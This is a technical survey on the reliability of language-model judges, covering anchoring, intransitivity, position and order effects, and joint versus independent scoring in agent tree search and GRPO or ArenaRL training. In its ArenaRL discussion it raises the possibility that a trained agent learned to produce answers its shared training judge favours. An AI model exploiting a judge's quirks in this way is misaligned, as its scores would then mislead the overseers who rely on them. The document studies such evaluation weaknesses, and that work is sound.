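How well a reference works depends on its quality. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, tested this with 22 models on the 750 prompts of a chatbot benchmark. By "anchor" they mean the reference, not the psychological effect. They used each model in turn as the reference, ranked the models by their results against it, and compared that ranking with one based on comparing every pair of models.

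With DeepSeek-v3 as the judge, the best reference was Gemma 3 27B, a mid-ranked model. Using it as the reference gave a ranking with a Kendall's tau of 0.957 with the full ranking. The worst reference was o3, the strongest model, with 0.818, and one of the weakest models did almost as badly. On about 500 of the 750 prompts, o3 beat every other model, so those prompts could not help rank the others.

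The researchers also counted how often two models got different verdicts against the same reference. This happened 45% of the time with o3 as the reference and 61% of the time with o3 Mini, a more average model. To detect that one model beats another in 55% of the prompts where their verdicts differ, the benchmark would need about 1,370 prompts with o3 as the reference and 1,010 with o3 Mini, but it has only 750.

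This fits the failure in *QUEST*, where the teacher was so much better than the agent that nearly every verdict was a loss. In a search, the finished task would be a similarly poor reference because every half-finished attempt would lose to it. The opening screen would also be a poor reference because almost any useful action would beat it.

A half-finished screen might work better as the reference. The search could add the same one to every joint call and subtract its score from the siblings' scores. In the Bing example, if this screen gets 0.9 in the home page call and 0.1 in the settings call, the best home page action has a value of −0.1 and the best settings action 0.5, so the search picks the right branch. This adds one image to each call. Don-Yehiya and colleagues advise against using a reference to rank three or fewer models. That advice seems sensible for siblings too, so the search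 could compare siblings directly and use the reference only to compare actions from different groups.

### Cycles in the judge's preferences

The most thorough remedy is to compare actions from across the tree and combine the results into one ranking. If the judge prefers A to B and B to C, the ranking puts A above C. That inference fails when the judge's preferences are intransitive, meaning it would choose C over A in a direct comparison.

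Tripathi and colleagues tested language-model judges for intransitive preferences on chatbot answers from the UltraFeedback dataset, varying the order of the answers to limit position bias. They found such preferences in 10.8% of samples with Llama 3 8B as the judge and 7.6% with Llama 3 70B.

The rate of intransitive judgments can depend on how similar the candidates are. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4-Turbo compare answers from three models at a time. When the models differed clearly in strength, 4.0% of the triples were intransitive. When all three were close, 8.5% were. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the rate was between 21% and 23% whatever the gap. Deciding each comparison by coin toss would make 25% of triples intransitive, so GPT-3.5-Turbo was probably choosing almost at random, or by some irrelevant feature. Position bias accounted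 for only part of the intransitivity in both judges.

A low rate per triple can still affect many groups. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, found violation rates of only 0.8% to 4.1% when judges compared summaries, yet 33% to 67% of the source documents had at least one cycle. Five siblings contain ten triples. If 8% of triples were cyclic and the cycles were independent, 57% of sibling groups would contain one. (They aren't quite independent, because triples share pairs.)

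Some of these contradictions are harmless. According to *TrustJudge* (2025), most of them involve ties, as when a judge finds A equal to B and B equal to C but prefers A to C. This can happen when the differences between A and B and between B and C are each too small to notice, but the combined difference between A and C is not. A true cycle, in which the judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, is harder to excuse. *ELSPR* attributes much of the problem to ambiguous pairs in judges' training data, so cleaner data could reduce it.

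Intransitivity also undermines rankings that depend on a single reference. Xu and colleagues found that the order of 20 models changed with the model they used as the reference. When they compared every pair of models and combined the results with a Bradley–Terry fit, the rank correlation with human votes rose from 95.0% to 96.4%. The improvement is small, but each result averaged over hundreds of prompts, which had largely cancelled out individual cycles. A search has no such average when it chooses between two actions.

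### One ranking for the whole tree

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *LLaMA-Berry*, built a ranking of this kind into a search for solutions to mathematics problems. Each node of their tree is a complete solution, and its children are attempts to improve it. The method turns comparisons into values in five steps:

1. A small trained judge compares every pair of solutions in the tree and records the winner.
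2. If A beats B and B beats C, the method also counts A as beating C, whatever the judge said about that pair.
3. Each solution gets a Borda count, the number of solutions it beats.
4. When two solutions have the same count, the judge's probability for that pair decides their order.
5. The solution in position $k$ of $n$ gets the value $1 - (k-1)/(n-1)$.

With five solutions, the values are 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0. The search then mixes each value with a win rate against neighbouring solutions in the tree. Because the ranking covers the whole tree, the best of a weak group no longer gets a high value just for beating its siblings.

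The second step is risky when the judge makes a mistake. Suppose the judge compares every pair of five solutions correctly, except that it prefers the worst to the best. Counting only the direct verdicts gives the solutions, from best to worst, 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1 wins, which preserves most of the order. But if the method adds the implied wins, every solution beats every other, because each of the middle three beats the worst, the worst beats the best, and the best beats the middle three. The Borda counts are then all equal, and the tie-break has to rely on the same verdicts that contained the mistake.

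The full method solved 96.1% of the grade-school problems in GSM8K and eight of the 30 problems from the two 2024 AIME contests, using LLaMA-3.1-8B to write the solutions and 16 rounds of search. A version in which the model evaluated its own solutions solved 81.4% and two of 30. That version lacked both the trained judge and the Borda count, so the difference doesn't show how much the ranking contributed. Training the judge on millions of pairs could account for much of the difference.

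The values are also relative to one tree. The top solution gets 1 even if every solution is wrong, so its value can't serve as a stopping criterion or as a reward across problems. Values can also go out of date. A solution that scores 1 in the third round may score 0.5 by the tenth, and a max backup would keep the old value unless the search recomputed the whole tree.

Comparing every pair also takes many calls to the judge. A tree with 100 actions has 4,950 pairs, or 9,900 calls if the judge sees each pair in both orders. But a common scale doesn't require all of them. In a Bradley–Terry fit, two groups with no comparisons between them have separate, arbitrary zero points, and a single comparison between the groups begins to connect them. For 20 sibling groups, 19 comparisons between group winners would be enough to link every group to the rest. In the Bing example, the judge would only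 have to compare the home page's own menu with the list of search engines. With so few links, though, one wrong verdict could misplace a whole branch, so the search should repeat the comparisons that decide where it goes next.

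## Whether joint judging reduces anchoring or moves it

Experiments on similar judges mostly suggest that scoring sibling actions jointly, rather than one at a time, adds new anchors, although Tang and colleagues claim that it reduces anchoring. A joint judge could anchor on a number already in the prompt, the first candidate it reads, the first score it writes, or a sibling that is much better or worse than the rest.

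| Possible anchor | Independent score | Pairwise verdict | Joint scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number already in the prompt | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| First candidate read | No | Yes | Yes |
| First score written | No | No | Yes |
| Extreme sibling | No | Yes | Yes |

An independent call with no example scores or earlier verdicts in its prompt contains none of these anchors. An example score that is the same in every call should rarely change the siblings' order. If the score varied between calls, joint judging could reduce anchoring, because all the siblings in a joint call would be judged with the same example score.

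### How one score can affect the next

A language model writes from left to right, and whatever it has written becomes part of the input for the rest. If $x$ is the whole prompt, with all the siblings in it, the probability that the judge writes the scores $y_1, \dots, y_k$ is

$$P(y_1,\dots,y_k \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{k} P(y_t \mid x,\ y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

So the first score can depend on every sibling's screenshot, and the fifth can also depend on the four scores before it. This applies to any judge that writes an array of scores, including Agent Alpha's.

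Suppose the menu should score 0.3, the settings address 0.8 and Bing's home page 0.2, and the judge scores them in that order. If each later score moves 30% of the way towards the one before it, the judge gives 0.30, 0.65 and 0.34. Bing's home page scores higher than the menu because it came after a strong action. The settings address still scores highest, but its score is 0.15 too low, which matters when the search compares it with actions elsewhere in the tree. If the settings address had come first, followed by the menu and then Bing's home page, the same pull would have kept all three in the right order.

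A sibling can also provide useful information. A screenshot of the settings page shows the judge that Chrome has a list of search engines, which might rightly lower the score it gives Bing's home page. A score that changes when the siblings change is therefore not necessarily wrong, but if it changes when only their order changes, something irrelevant has affected it.

### A number already in the prompt

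*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany et al., 2026) reports the largest experiment on anchoring in language-model judges. Eight models scored 20 texts from 0 to 5. Some prompts had only the task, the text and the scoring criteria. Others added a note describing the text as a revision, with an attempt number and a prior score. The prior score was a random number below the pass mark of 4, so it carried no information about the text, but the judges weren't told this.

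| Judge | Change in average score | Change in pass rate, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

The drop in score was statistically significant for every judge except Llama 3.1 8B. It averaged 0.05 points for code review and about 0.3 for summaries, creative writing and factual answers. Perhaps judges rely less on an earlier verdict when they can check the work themselves, though the experiment didn't test that.

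The number may not have caused the whole drop. The note also implied that an earlier judge had rejected the text, which could lower a score whatever the number was. To separate the two effects, Kapetanovic and colleagues varied the prior score from 1.0 to 3.9 for two texts, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. For a piece of creative writing, the note lowered the average score from 5.00 to 4.36, but which prior score it gave made almost no difference. For a summary, the judge's score rose and fell with the prior score, which is anchoring in the strict sense. They used the same summary to test two remedies.

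| Prompt | Change caused by the note | Change per point of prior score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | −0.43 | +0.27 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | −0.63 | +0.51 |
| Warning to disregard the note | −0.46 | −0.01 |

With the warning, the score no longer followed the number, but the note still lowered the score by about as much as before. Reasoning step by step made both effects larger. These results come from one text and one judge, and the warning worked better in another test, where GPT-4.1 sorted 219 marketing messages by whether they broke the rules. A note with a wrong earlier label cut its accuracy by 7.8 points, but adding the warning eliminated the drop.

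For tree search, these results apply most directly to a judge that receives an earlier score for the same action. Budget-Aware Value Tree is a similar case because its judge receives the parent's value, although that value is at least informative. The results are weaker evidence about joint scoring, where the earlier numbers are the judge's own scores for other actions.

### Scores the judge has already written

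*Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara, 2024) includes an early test of this second kind of anchor. GPT-4 scored news summaries on coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance, all in one output. Its coherence and consistency scores had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.32 for human experts. Part of GPT-4's high correlation could come from a general impression of each summary, which might also affect scores given in separate calls.

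In their other test, Stureborg and colleagues changed only the position of the coherence score. GPT-3.5's agreement with experts on coherence, measured by Kendall's tau, was 0.400 when it scored coherence first, and 0.391, 0.359 and 0.368 when it scored coherence second, third and fourth. The decline is small, but it suggests that earlier scores interfered with later ones. They recommend scoring one attribute per call.

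More recent judges may be less affected. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) found that judges were less accurate in seven of eight settings when they judged several criteria in one call rather than separately. Qwen2.5 3B became more lenient and its verdicts shifted with a criterion's position, while GPT-OSS-20B changed much less. In both experiments, judges scored one item on several criteria, so the results don't show what happens when a judge scores several actions on the same criterion.

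*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes a method that marks the first mistake in each of several attempts at a problem. It searches for the set of marks to which a language model assigns the highest probability. Identical marks for every attempt could get a very high probability even when the mistakes are in different places, because a run of identical marks makes another one more likely. This is the kind of effect expected from anchoring.

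*Judged in Company* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) reports the most thorough experiment on joint scoring. Five open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters judged 2,000 social-media comments for harm, 2,000 science answers from students for correctness and 2,000 reviews for star rating. The models judged each item alone and in random batches of 25. One student correctly wrote that an organism's "optimum condition is in his range of tolerance". Qwen3-4B marked this answer correct on its own, but only partially correct in two of three batches.

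Judging comments and science answers in a new random batch changed 11% to 22% of decisions, such as whether a comment was harmful. Renaming the items or rewording the instructions changed 4% to 8%. For four larger models, with 14 to 32 billion parameters, a new batch changed 6% to 15%. The star ratings were easier to judge, and only 3% to 4% of those decisions changed.

Decisions about the first item in a batch were the most stable. When most of the other items changed order, 4% of those decisions changed, compared with 10% to 12% for items in the later positions tested. This fits the idea that scores the judge has already written influence later ones, since it scores the first item before writing any others.

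Xie and Alanwar then tested this directly by stopping the model just before it scored a chosen item and editing the text so far. Replacing the earlier scores with scores from another batch, while keeping all the items the same, changed 7% to 23% of decisions. Replacing the other items and keeping the scores changed 9% to 26%. Some of these changes may have come from the mismatch between items and scores. Xie and Alanwar also counted changed decisions without recording whether scores moved towards the earlier ones, so the experiment shows that written scores influence later ones but not that they act as anchors.

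A search compares fewer sibling actions than there were items in these batches, although even in batches of five, 9% to 16% of decisions differed from those made on the same items alone. More importantly, the experiment measured whether an item crossed a threshold, while a search depends on whether two siblings swap places.

When the majority verdict from fifteen batches differed from the independent verdict, the majority verdict was right more often in four of the ten combinations of model and task. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so a benchmark that reports only accuracy would miss most of these changes in verdict.

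### A very good or very bad sibling

An extreme sibling may push the other actions' scores away from its own, the contrast effect that Thurstone described. *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested for this with passages from a search-engine benchmark. Each batch began with passages that human assessors had rated either 3 (highly relevant to the query) or 0 (irrelevant). The same passages, which the assessors had all rated 2, followed in both cases. These are the average scores the models gave these later passages over ten search topics.

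| Judge | 4 then 4: after relevant | 4 then 4: after irrelevant | 8 then 8: after relevant | 8 then 8: after irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.37 | 1.86 | 1.30 | 1.86 |
| GPT-4 | 1.08 | 1.67 | 1.29 | 2.06 |
| Llama 2 13B | 1.68 | 2.07 | 1.97 | 2.10 |
| Llama 2 70B | 1.65 | 2.04 | 1.75 | 1.70 |

In the short batches, every judge gave the same passages lower scores after good passages than after bad ones, which is the opposite of what anchoring on the first score would produce. In the long batches, only Llama 2 70B showed the reverse pattern, and only slightly. The models are old. The extreme passages also always came first, so the experiment can't separate the effect of reading them from the effect of having scored them.

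GPT-4's difference in the short batches is about a fifth of the scale. If the difference were proportional on Agent Alpha's scale of −1 to 1, an action would score about 0.4 higher after useless siblings than after excellent ones. This might not change the order within either group, but it would make the best action in a weak group look stronger than it is, which is how the search went wrong in the earlier example with Bing's home page.

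### Replacing or adding a candidate

Choice-set sensitivity is a more serious fault for a search because it changes the order of two candidates. Tripathi and colleagues tested for it with four chatbot answers to the same prompt. They had the judge rank A, B and C, then A, B and D, and counted how often the order of A and B reversed.

| Judge | Swapped answer last | Swapped answer first |
|---|---|---|
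| Llama 3 8B | 10.5% | 17.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.1% | 13.5% |

A and B stayed in the same order in the prompt, so a change in their order can't explain the reversals. Reversals were more common when the swapped answer came first, which suggests that what the judge reads first has extra influence. However, Tripathi and colleagues don't report how often the judges reversed A and B when they ranked the same three answers twice, so some of the reversals may be random variation between runs. This experiment is still the closest of these to judging sibling actions, because it measured how judges ordered alternative answers to the same task.

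A larger experiment did measure the drift. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, studied Jev, a commercial model that assigns a probability to each option in a list. The task was mostly to choose which of two labels described a customer's request, and the researchers then added a third label. They measured the change in

$$L = \ln\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

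where A is the correct label and B is the strongest wrong one. If the third label were truly irrelevant to this choice, $L$ would stay the same. In fact, every type of added label changed it, typically by 0.20 to 0.52, which multiplies or divides the odds by 1.2 to 1.7. Random variation between runs was 0.15 to 0.17. In one of the datasets, an unrelated or merely similar label changed the model's top choice for 5% to 6% of requests, and a paraphrase of B changed it for 15%.

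Huber and colleagues described a well-known decoy effect in people, the attraction effect, in 1982. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) explains that it occurs when people reverse their choice between two options after a third is added, the decoy, which is clearly worse than one of them but not clearly worse than the other. In the Bing task, the decoy could be an action that opens the settings at the wrong section. This is clearly worse than opening them at the right section but not clearly worse than opening the menu, so it might make opening the right section look better than opening the menu.

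Rajput and colleagues found a different effect. A label similar to B took probability from B, making the correct label about 10% more likely relative to B. A label similar to A had no clear effect. This splitting is natural when probabilities have to add up to 1, and it could also occur in a vote. If three of five siblings open the menu in slightly different ways, they may split the votes. Joint scores don't have to add up to a fixed total, so they may not have this problem.

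Asking a separate yes-or-no question about each label removed nearly all of the other labels' influence, but the model then chose the correct label 8.7 points less often. A more stable format can therefore be less accurate, so an experiment that measured only anchoring couldn't show which format a search should use.

### The order of the siblings

The order of the candidates can change a judge's verdict. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), models from four open families compared pairs of answers in both orders, and the winner changed in 55.4% of pairs. Random verdicts would change the winner in 50%, so position often outweighed the difference between the answers. These models are fairly old, and stronger judges may do better.

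The best evidence on joint scoring is from *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions* (Frohmann, Alavi and colleagues, 2026), which scored several candidate answers to the same query in ten random orders. For 65.4% of queries, changing the order changed whether a model with no special training gave the right answer the top score. This measure is strict, because a query counts if even one of the ten orders gives a different result.

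Their method also shows that order can change the results even when no score depends on an earlier one. It puts a fixed placeholder where each score would go and reads the probabilities of all the possible scores in a single pass. If Agent Alpha read its scores this way, it would avoid anchoring on its first score, but probably not position bias.

Independent scoring also has order effects. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) describes judges that favour a score because of where its description appears in the list of possible scores. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that scores change with details such as whether the scale uses Roman numerals, though stronger judges were generally less sensitive. These effects matter less when scoring siblings because every call can use the same list and numerals.

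There is less evidence on multimodal judges. *Hearing the Order* (2025) studies position bias in models that process audio, and cites earlier work that found it in models that process images and video. *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) includes a joint format whose prompt forbids equal scores, so position could decide between two equally good candidates. No published experiment seems to have tested contrast, decoy or order effects in a judge that scores several screenshots together.

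### What shuffling and averaging can fix

The easiest precaution is to shuffle the siblings before each joint call. This stops position bias from always favouring the action the agent proposed first, though it doesn't remove the bias from any single call. The bias becomes random error, which a max backup can still pass up the tree.

Averaging scores over several orders can reduce position bias further. Suppose a sibling in position $s$ gets a bonus $b_s$ regardless of its quality. Judging two siblings in one order and then in reverse gives both the same average bonus, but with three siblings the averages can differ. If only the first position gets a bonus, of 0.1, the siblings at the two ends each gain 0.05 on average and the middle one gains nothing.

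Rotating the order solves this because each sibling occupies each position once across ABC, BCA and CAB, so all three get the same total bonus. But B comes directly after A in two of these orders and never directly after C. If each score is pulled towards the previous one, B's score still depends more on A's than on C's. Using all six orders would balance this too. The table assumes that each call includes the starting screenshot and one more per sibling.

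| Method | Calls, k = 3 | Calls, k = 5 | Images, k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint, one order | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Joint, one order and its reverse | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| Joint, all rotations | 3 | 5 | 30 |
| Joint, all orders | 6 | 120 | 720 |
| Independent | 3 | 5 | 10 |

With five siblings, a full set of rotations takes as many calls as independent scoring and three times as many images. Using a single order saves calls and images, but leaves any bias from that order in the scores.

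Averaging also works more slowly than one might expect. Let $D$ be the share of the variation in a judge's scores that comes from the other items and their order. Xie and Alanwar show that, for a threshold in the middle of the scores, the fraction of decisions that change between two random batches is roughly

$$\frac{\sqrt{2D}}{\pi}$$

when $D$ is small. If the context accounts for only 1% of the variation, it still changes 4.5% of decisions. Reducing that variation to a quarter, which takes four independent contexts, only halves the number of changes.

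Reordering a batch can't remove the influence of which items are in it. In the experiment, taking a majority vote over five orders still left 60% to 69% of the changes between batches, and nine orders left 52% to 60%. Averaging over orders would therefore not correct the effect of an unusually good or bad action in a group of siblings. Subtracting the score of a half-finished reference screen, as suggested earlier, might cancel part of this effect, because an extreme sibling should shift that score too.

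Another option is to train the judge. Frohmann and colleagues show a model the same candidates in two orders and penalise it for giving a candidate different scores. They also train it on target scores for relevance, because a judge could otherwise learn to be consistently wrong. The training reduced the order effect without eliminating it. The set of candidates that passed a threshold changed less between single orders with the trained model than between averages of ten orders with the untrained one.

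Some measures of position bias can miss the effect of order on individual preferences. *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking* (Bito, Ren and He, 2026) found that a model can favour no position on average and still change its preference between two items when their order changes. *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026) tested several corrections for models that assign items to ordered categories, and none eliminated the bias.

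Independent scoring avoids all of this, and it may cost less than the number of calls suggests. Many providers charge less for text that a model has recently processed, a discount known as prompt caching. Let $S$ be the length of the shared material, $L$ the length of each sibling's own material, and $c$ the price of cached input relative to new input. Ignoring output and the cost of storing the cache, the input cost per sibling is

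$$cS + L \ \text{ for independent calls,} \qquad \frac{S}{k} + L \ \text{ for a joint call without caching}$$

Xie and Alanwar put $c$ at 0.1 or less for Anthropic's models and recent OpenAI models. With five siblings, $1/k$ is 0.2, so independent calls that use the cache would be cheaper than a joint call that doesn't. A joint call that also used the cache would save at most another 8% of the price of the shared material per sibling. The provider can cache the shared material only if it comes first in the prompt and is long enough. In a tree search, the starting screenshot also changes at every node, so each node would add the price of storing a new one.

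## Whether finer distinctions between near-equal actions are real

The order in which siblings are presented can most easily change a verdict when they are nearly equal. Comparison could also help most in these cases, because independent scores often tie. Its supporters and critics agree that it separates similar candidates more sharply than separate scoring does, but they disagree about whether this reflects a difference in quality or results from making the judge pick a winner.

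Most of the evidence comes from agent training rather than tree search. An agent attempts the same task several times, a judge assesses the attempts, and training makes the agent more likely to repeat the better ones. Training therefore depends on the differences between attempts, as search depends on the differences between sibling actions.

### Signal and noise within a group

Suppose the true quality of the candidates in a group has a standard deviation of $\sigma_q$, and each score carries an independent random error with a standard deviation of $\sigma_e$. The signal-to-noise ratio of the group is

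$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_e^2}$$

*Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) uses this ratio to calculate how often a judge puts a candidate on the correct side of the group's average. If the errors are normally distributed and the group is large, a candidate one standard deviation above average lands on the correct side 84% of the time when the ratio is 1. This falls to 69% at a ratio of 1/4 and to 54%, little better than chance, at 1/100.

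A judge can look accurate overall and still have a low ratio within groups. Landesberg had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts. The scores correlated with the reference ratings at 0.47 across all answers, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Much of the overall agreement came from prompts whose answers were all good or all poor, and that agreement doesn't help in choosing between answers to the same prompt.

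The usual training method, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), can make a low ratio more harmful. It uses the advantage formula from *QUEST*, which divides by the group's standard deviation. Here are two invented groups of four attempts:

| Attempt | Score, varied group | Advantage | Score, close group | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 1.41 | 0.86 | 1.41 |
| B | 0.50 | 0 | 0.85 | 0 |
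| C | 0.50 | 0 | 0.85 | 0 |
| D | 0.20 | −1.41 | 0.84 | −1.41 |

If all four attempts in the close group deserve 0.85, the differences of 0.01 are noise. Yet the agent learns to prefer A to D exactly as strongly as in the varied group, where the gap between them is 0.60 instead of 0.02. Gao, Shi and colleagues note in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) that with only two attempts, the division removes everything except which one scored higher.

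*Pref-GRPO* (2025), on training image generators, calls this an "illusory advantage". *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a minimum for the noise in each training update. This minimum is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards, so halving their standard deviation quadruples it. In *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), the reward for a recommendation is the share of people who named the recommended item. An item named by one person out of 40 can then get the same advantage as an item named by all 40, if nobody named anything else in its group. This is a worst case, and one of the paper's models trained normally with the same scaling.

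A simple remedy is to stop dividing by the standard deviation. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that this improved results when rewards were noisy and finely graded, but made little difference when they were sparse and noise-free. Tree search doesn't divide by the standard deviation. UCT uses the scores as they are, so a false difference of 0.01 has very little effect unless the judge exaggerates it.

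### How ArenaRL ranks attempts

In *ArenaRL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) replaced independent scores with a tournament when training agents based on Qwen3-8B to plan trips and write research reports. These tasks have no single correct answer.

They first examined the independent scores for one example task. They argue that as the agent improves, its attempts become more alike and their scores fall within a narrow range, such as 0.8 to 0.9. When they had the judge score the same attempts repeatedly, the noise was about as large as the spread within the group. The spread in a single round of scoring already includes this noise, so if the two are equal, almost none of the spread reflects real differences. But we can't tell from one example how common such groups are.

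In ArenaRL, the judge reads two attempts together, including their reasoning, tool use and final answers, and scores each one. To limit position bias, the judge scores them again in the opposite order, and the method adds each attempt's two scores.

The tournament has two stages. With eight attempts, it works like this:

1. The agent makes one attempt by always choosing its most probable next word, and seven more with random variation.
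2. The judge compares each of the seven with the first attempt, and the scores give a provisional ranking.
3. The provisional ranking sets the draw for a knockout, with first against eighth, second against seventh and so on, so the strongest attempts are unlikely to meet early.
4. The round in which an attempt loses determines its final rank. Scores from earlier comparisons decide the order of attempts that lose in the same round.

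For eight attempts, this takes 14 comparisons instead of the 28 needed to compare every pair, and for 16 attempts it takes 30 instead of 120. Zhang and colleagues trained an agent with each of five tournament designs, using groups of eight attempts. The win rate is the share of trip-planning tasks, excluding ties, in which judges preferred the agent's output to a fixed reference.

| Tournament | Comparisons for eight attempts | Win rate |
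|---|---|---|
| One reference attempt only | 7 | 27.8% |
| Swiss system | 12 | 28.3% |
| Double elimination, random draw | 14 | 30.2% |
| Seeded knockout | 14 | 32.5% |
| Every pair | 28 | 32.9% |

The last two rows differ by about one of the 250 test tasks, so the seeded knockout seems to be a good choice for large groups, though not for a few siblings.

The method then converts ranks into evenly spaced rewards from 1 down to 0 and applies the advantage formula. For four attempts, the advantages are always 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, even if the attempts are identical. Ranking therefore doesn't remove the amplification in the invented example above. It helps only if the judge orders close attempts more accurately when it compares them than when it scores each one alone.

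### What the results can and can't show

ArenaRL did much better than two methods that trained on independent scores, GRPO and its variant GSPO. All three started from an agent that had learned to imitate example runs.

| Training | Trip planning, win rate | Research reports, win rate | Writing, average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 16.4% | 16.7% | 72.2 |
| GRPO, independent scores | 16.4% | 25.2% | 73.6 |
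| GSPO, independent scores | 17.2% | 25.2% | 73.0 |
| ArenaRL | 41.8% | 64.3% | 80.3 |

The 41.8% is higher than the 32.5% because it comes from groups of 16 attempts rather than eight. Training on independent scores achieved almost nothing on trip planning, as expected if the scores were mostly noise.

The win rates on the research task cover only finished reports. ArenaRL's agent finished 99 of 100 and GRPO's finished 17, so GRPO's 25.2% win rate is based on 17 reports. Most of the unfinished reports ran out of room in the model's context. Telling a finished report from a missing one doesn't require fine distinctions, so a large part of ArenaRL's advantage on this task may not come from such distinctions.

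Two features of the experiment make even the trip-planning result hard to interpret. First, the judge in the GRPO and GSPO runs read only the final answer, while ArenaRL's judge also read the steps that led to it, so ArenaRL could have won because its judge had more information. Second, the final evaluation also used pairwise judging, and one of its two judges, Qwen3-Max, had also been the judge during ArenaRL's training. The agent may have learned to produce answers that Qwen3-Max in particular rates highly.

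*ArenaFlow* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, September 2026), a follow-up, largely settles the first problem. It added a method that compared every pair of attempts but showed the judge only the final answers. This method reached 32.2% on trip planning, against 16.4% for GRPO, so comparison helped even without the extra information. However, it made 960 judge calls per training step, against 128 for GRPO. Scoring each attempt seven times and averaging would have taken about as many calls, but nobody tested that. Zhang and colleagues did test a method that scales independent scores across the whole batch instead of within each group, and it reached only 16.8%. Dividing by a tiny group spread was therefore probably not the only problem with the independent scores.

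ArenaFlow has the judge mark the steps that decided each comparison and gives those steps more weight in training. It also collects useful strategies for later attempts. It reached 55.4%, compared with 35.9% for a version of ArenaRL trained without the imitation stage. Without the collected strategies, ArenaFlow reached only 41.2%, so most of the gain came from those strategies rather than better rankings.

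The second problem, the shared judge, also looks less serious after the follow-up. When GPT-5 replaced Qwen3-Max as ArenaFlow's training judge, the win rate was 56.8%, slightly higher than before, even though GPT-5 had no part in the final evaluation. The writing results also ease the concern, because those benchmarks use scores rather than a comparison with a reference text. On place searches from the map service Amap, which have explicit measures of success, ArenaRL raised accuracy, apparently from 75% to 83%, but this was relative to an unspecified baseline, not an agent trained on independent scores.

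Zhang and colleagues also checked ArenaRL's evaluation against human judgments and found that people agreed with the language-model judges 73.9% of the time. They take this as a sign that the gains don't just reflect one judge's preferences, which seems fair for the large differences in the table. But the check covered comparisons between an agent's output and the reference, many of which may have been easy. It didn't measure how often the judge was right about two similar attempts from the same agent, which the tournament depends on.

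### A wider spread is not evidence of accuracy

In the training experiment most similar to Agent Alpha's joint scoring, *AffectOmni*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions about people's emotions in videos. When a judge scored each response alone, over 73% of the scores fell between 9 and 10. When it saw all four responses in one prompt and was told to compare them and give them different ranks, the standard deviation of scores within a group rose from 4.9% of the mean to 13.8%.

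That is a large increase, but the instructions alone could have produced it. A judge that spread four identical responses over the scale would do just as well on this measure. Wang and colleagues also report that accuracy on their main benchmark rose from 69.78% to 71.89%. The same figures appear elsewhere in the paper as the results of training with one of its two new rewards and with both, so the rise may come from adding the second reward rather than from joint scoring.

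Testing whether the extra separation is real requires reference labels that don't depend on the judge. V1 used programs and answers that could be checked, and comparison did better than independent scoring. On Landesberg's 7,000 pairs of chatbot answers, choosing by independent scores achieved 21.1% of the possible improvement over a random choice, while direct comparison achieved 61.2%. About 500 of the pairs were deliberately easy, which raises both figures. In *To Reason or to Fabricate* (2026), small judges performed close to chance when they assessed single reasoning traces but ranked them well in pairs, though the labels came from another language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

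How much finer distinctions help seems to depend on the judge. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* compared training on true-or-false verdicts with training on ratings from 0 to 10. The ratings reduced ties in all eight settings. They led to better results than the verdicts in seven of eight comparisons with GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, but in only three of eight with the weaker judge. A weak judge can evidently break ties without adding much useful information.

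### Asking the same question fifty times

The most direct challenge to fine distinctions is a June 2026 study in which Yagubyan tested whether judges give the same judgment when asked again. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compared each of 29 pairs of similar answers 50 times, in random order, and also scored each answer 50 times on its own.

The judges departed from their usual verdict 13.6% of the time, but this average hides a sharp division:

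| Pairs | Number | Verdicts that differ | Votes for 90% stability | Votes for 95% stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 14 | 2.9% | 1 | 3 |
| Unstable | 15 | 23.6% | 15 | More than 50 |
| All | 29 | 13.6% | 3 | 11 |

Stability here is the chance that the majority of a given number of votes matches the majority of all 50. If every pair had the average disagreement rate of 13.6%, three independent votes would be enough for 95% stability. It takes 11 because the disagreements are concentrated in a few pairs where each extra vote helps little. A search that used 11 votes for each of the ten pairs among five siblings would need 110 calls per node, compared with one for joint scoring. It would make more sense to ask three times about each pair and add votes only where the answers differ.

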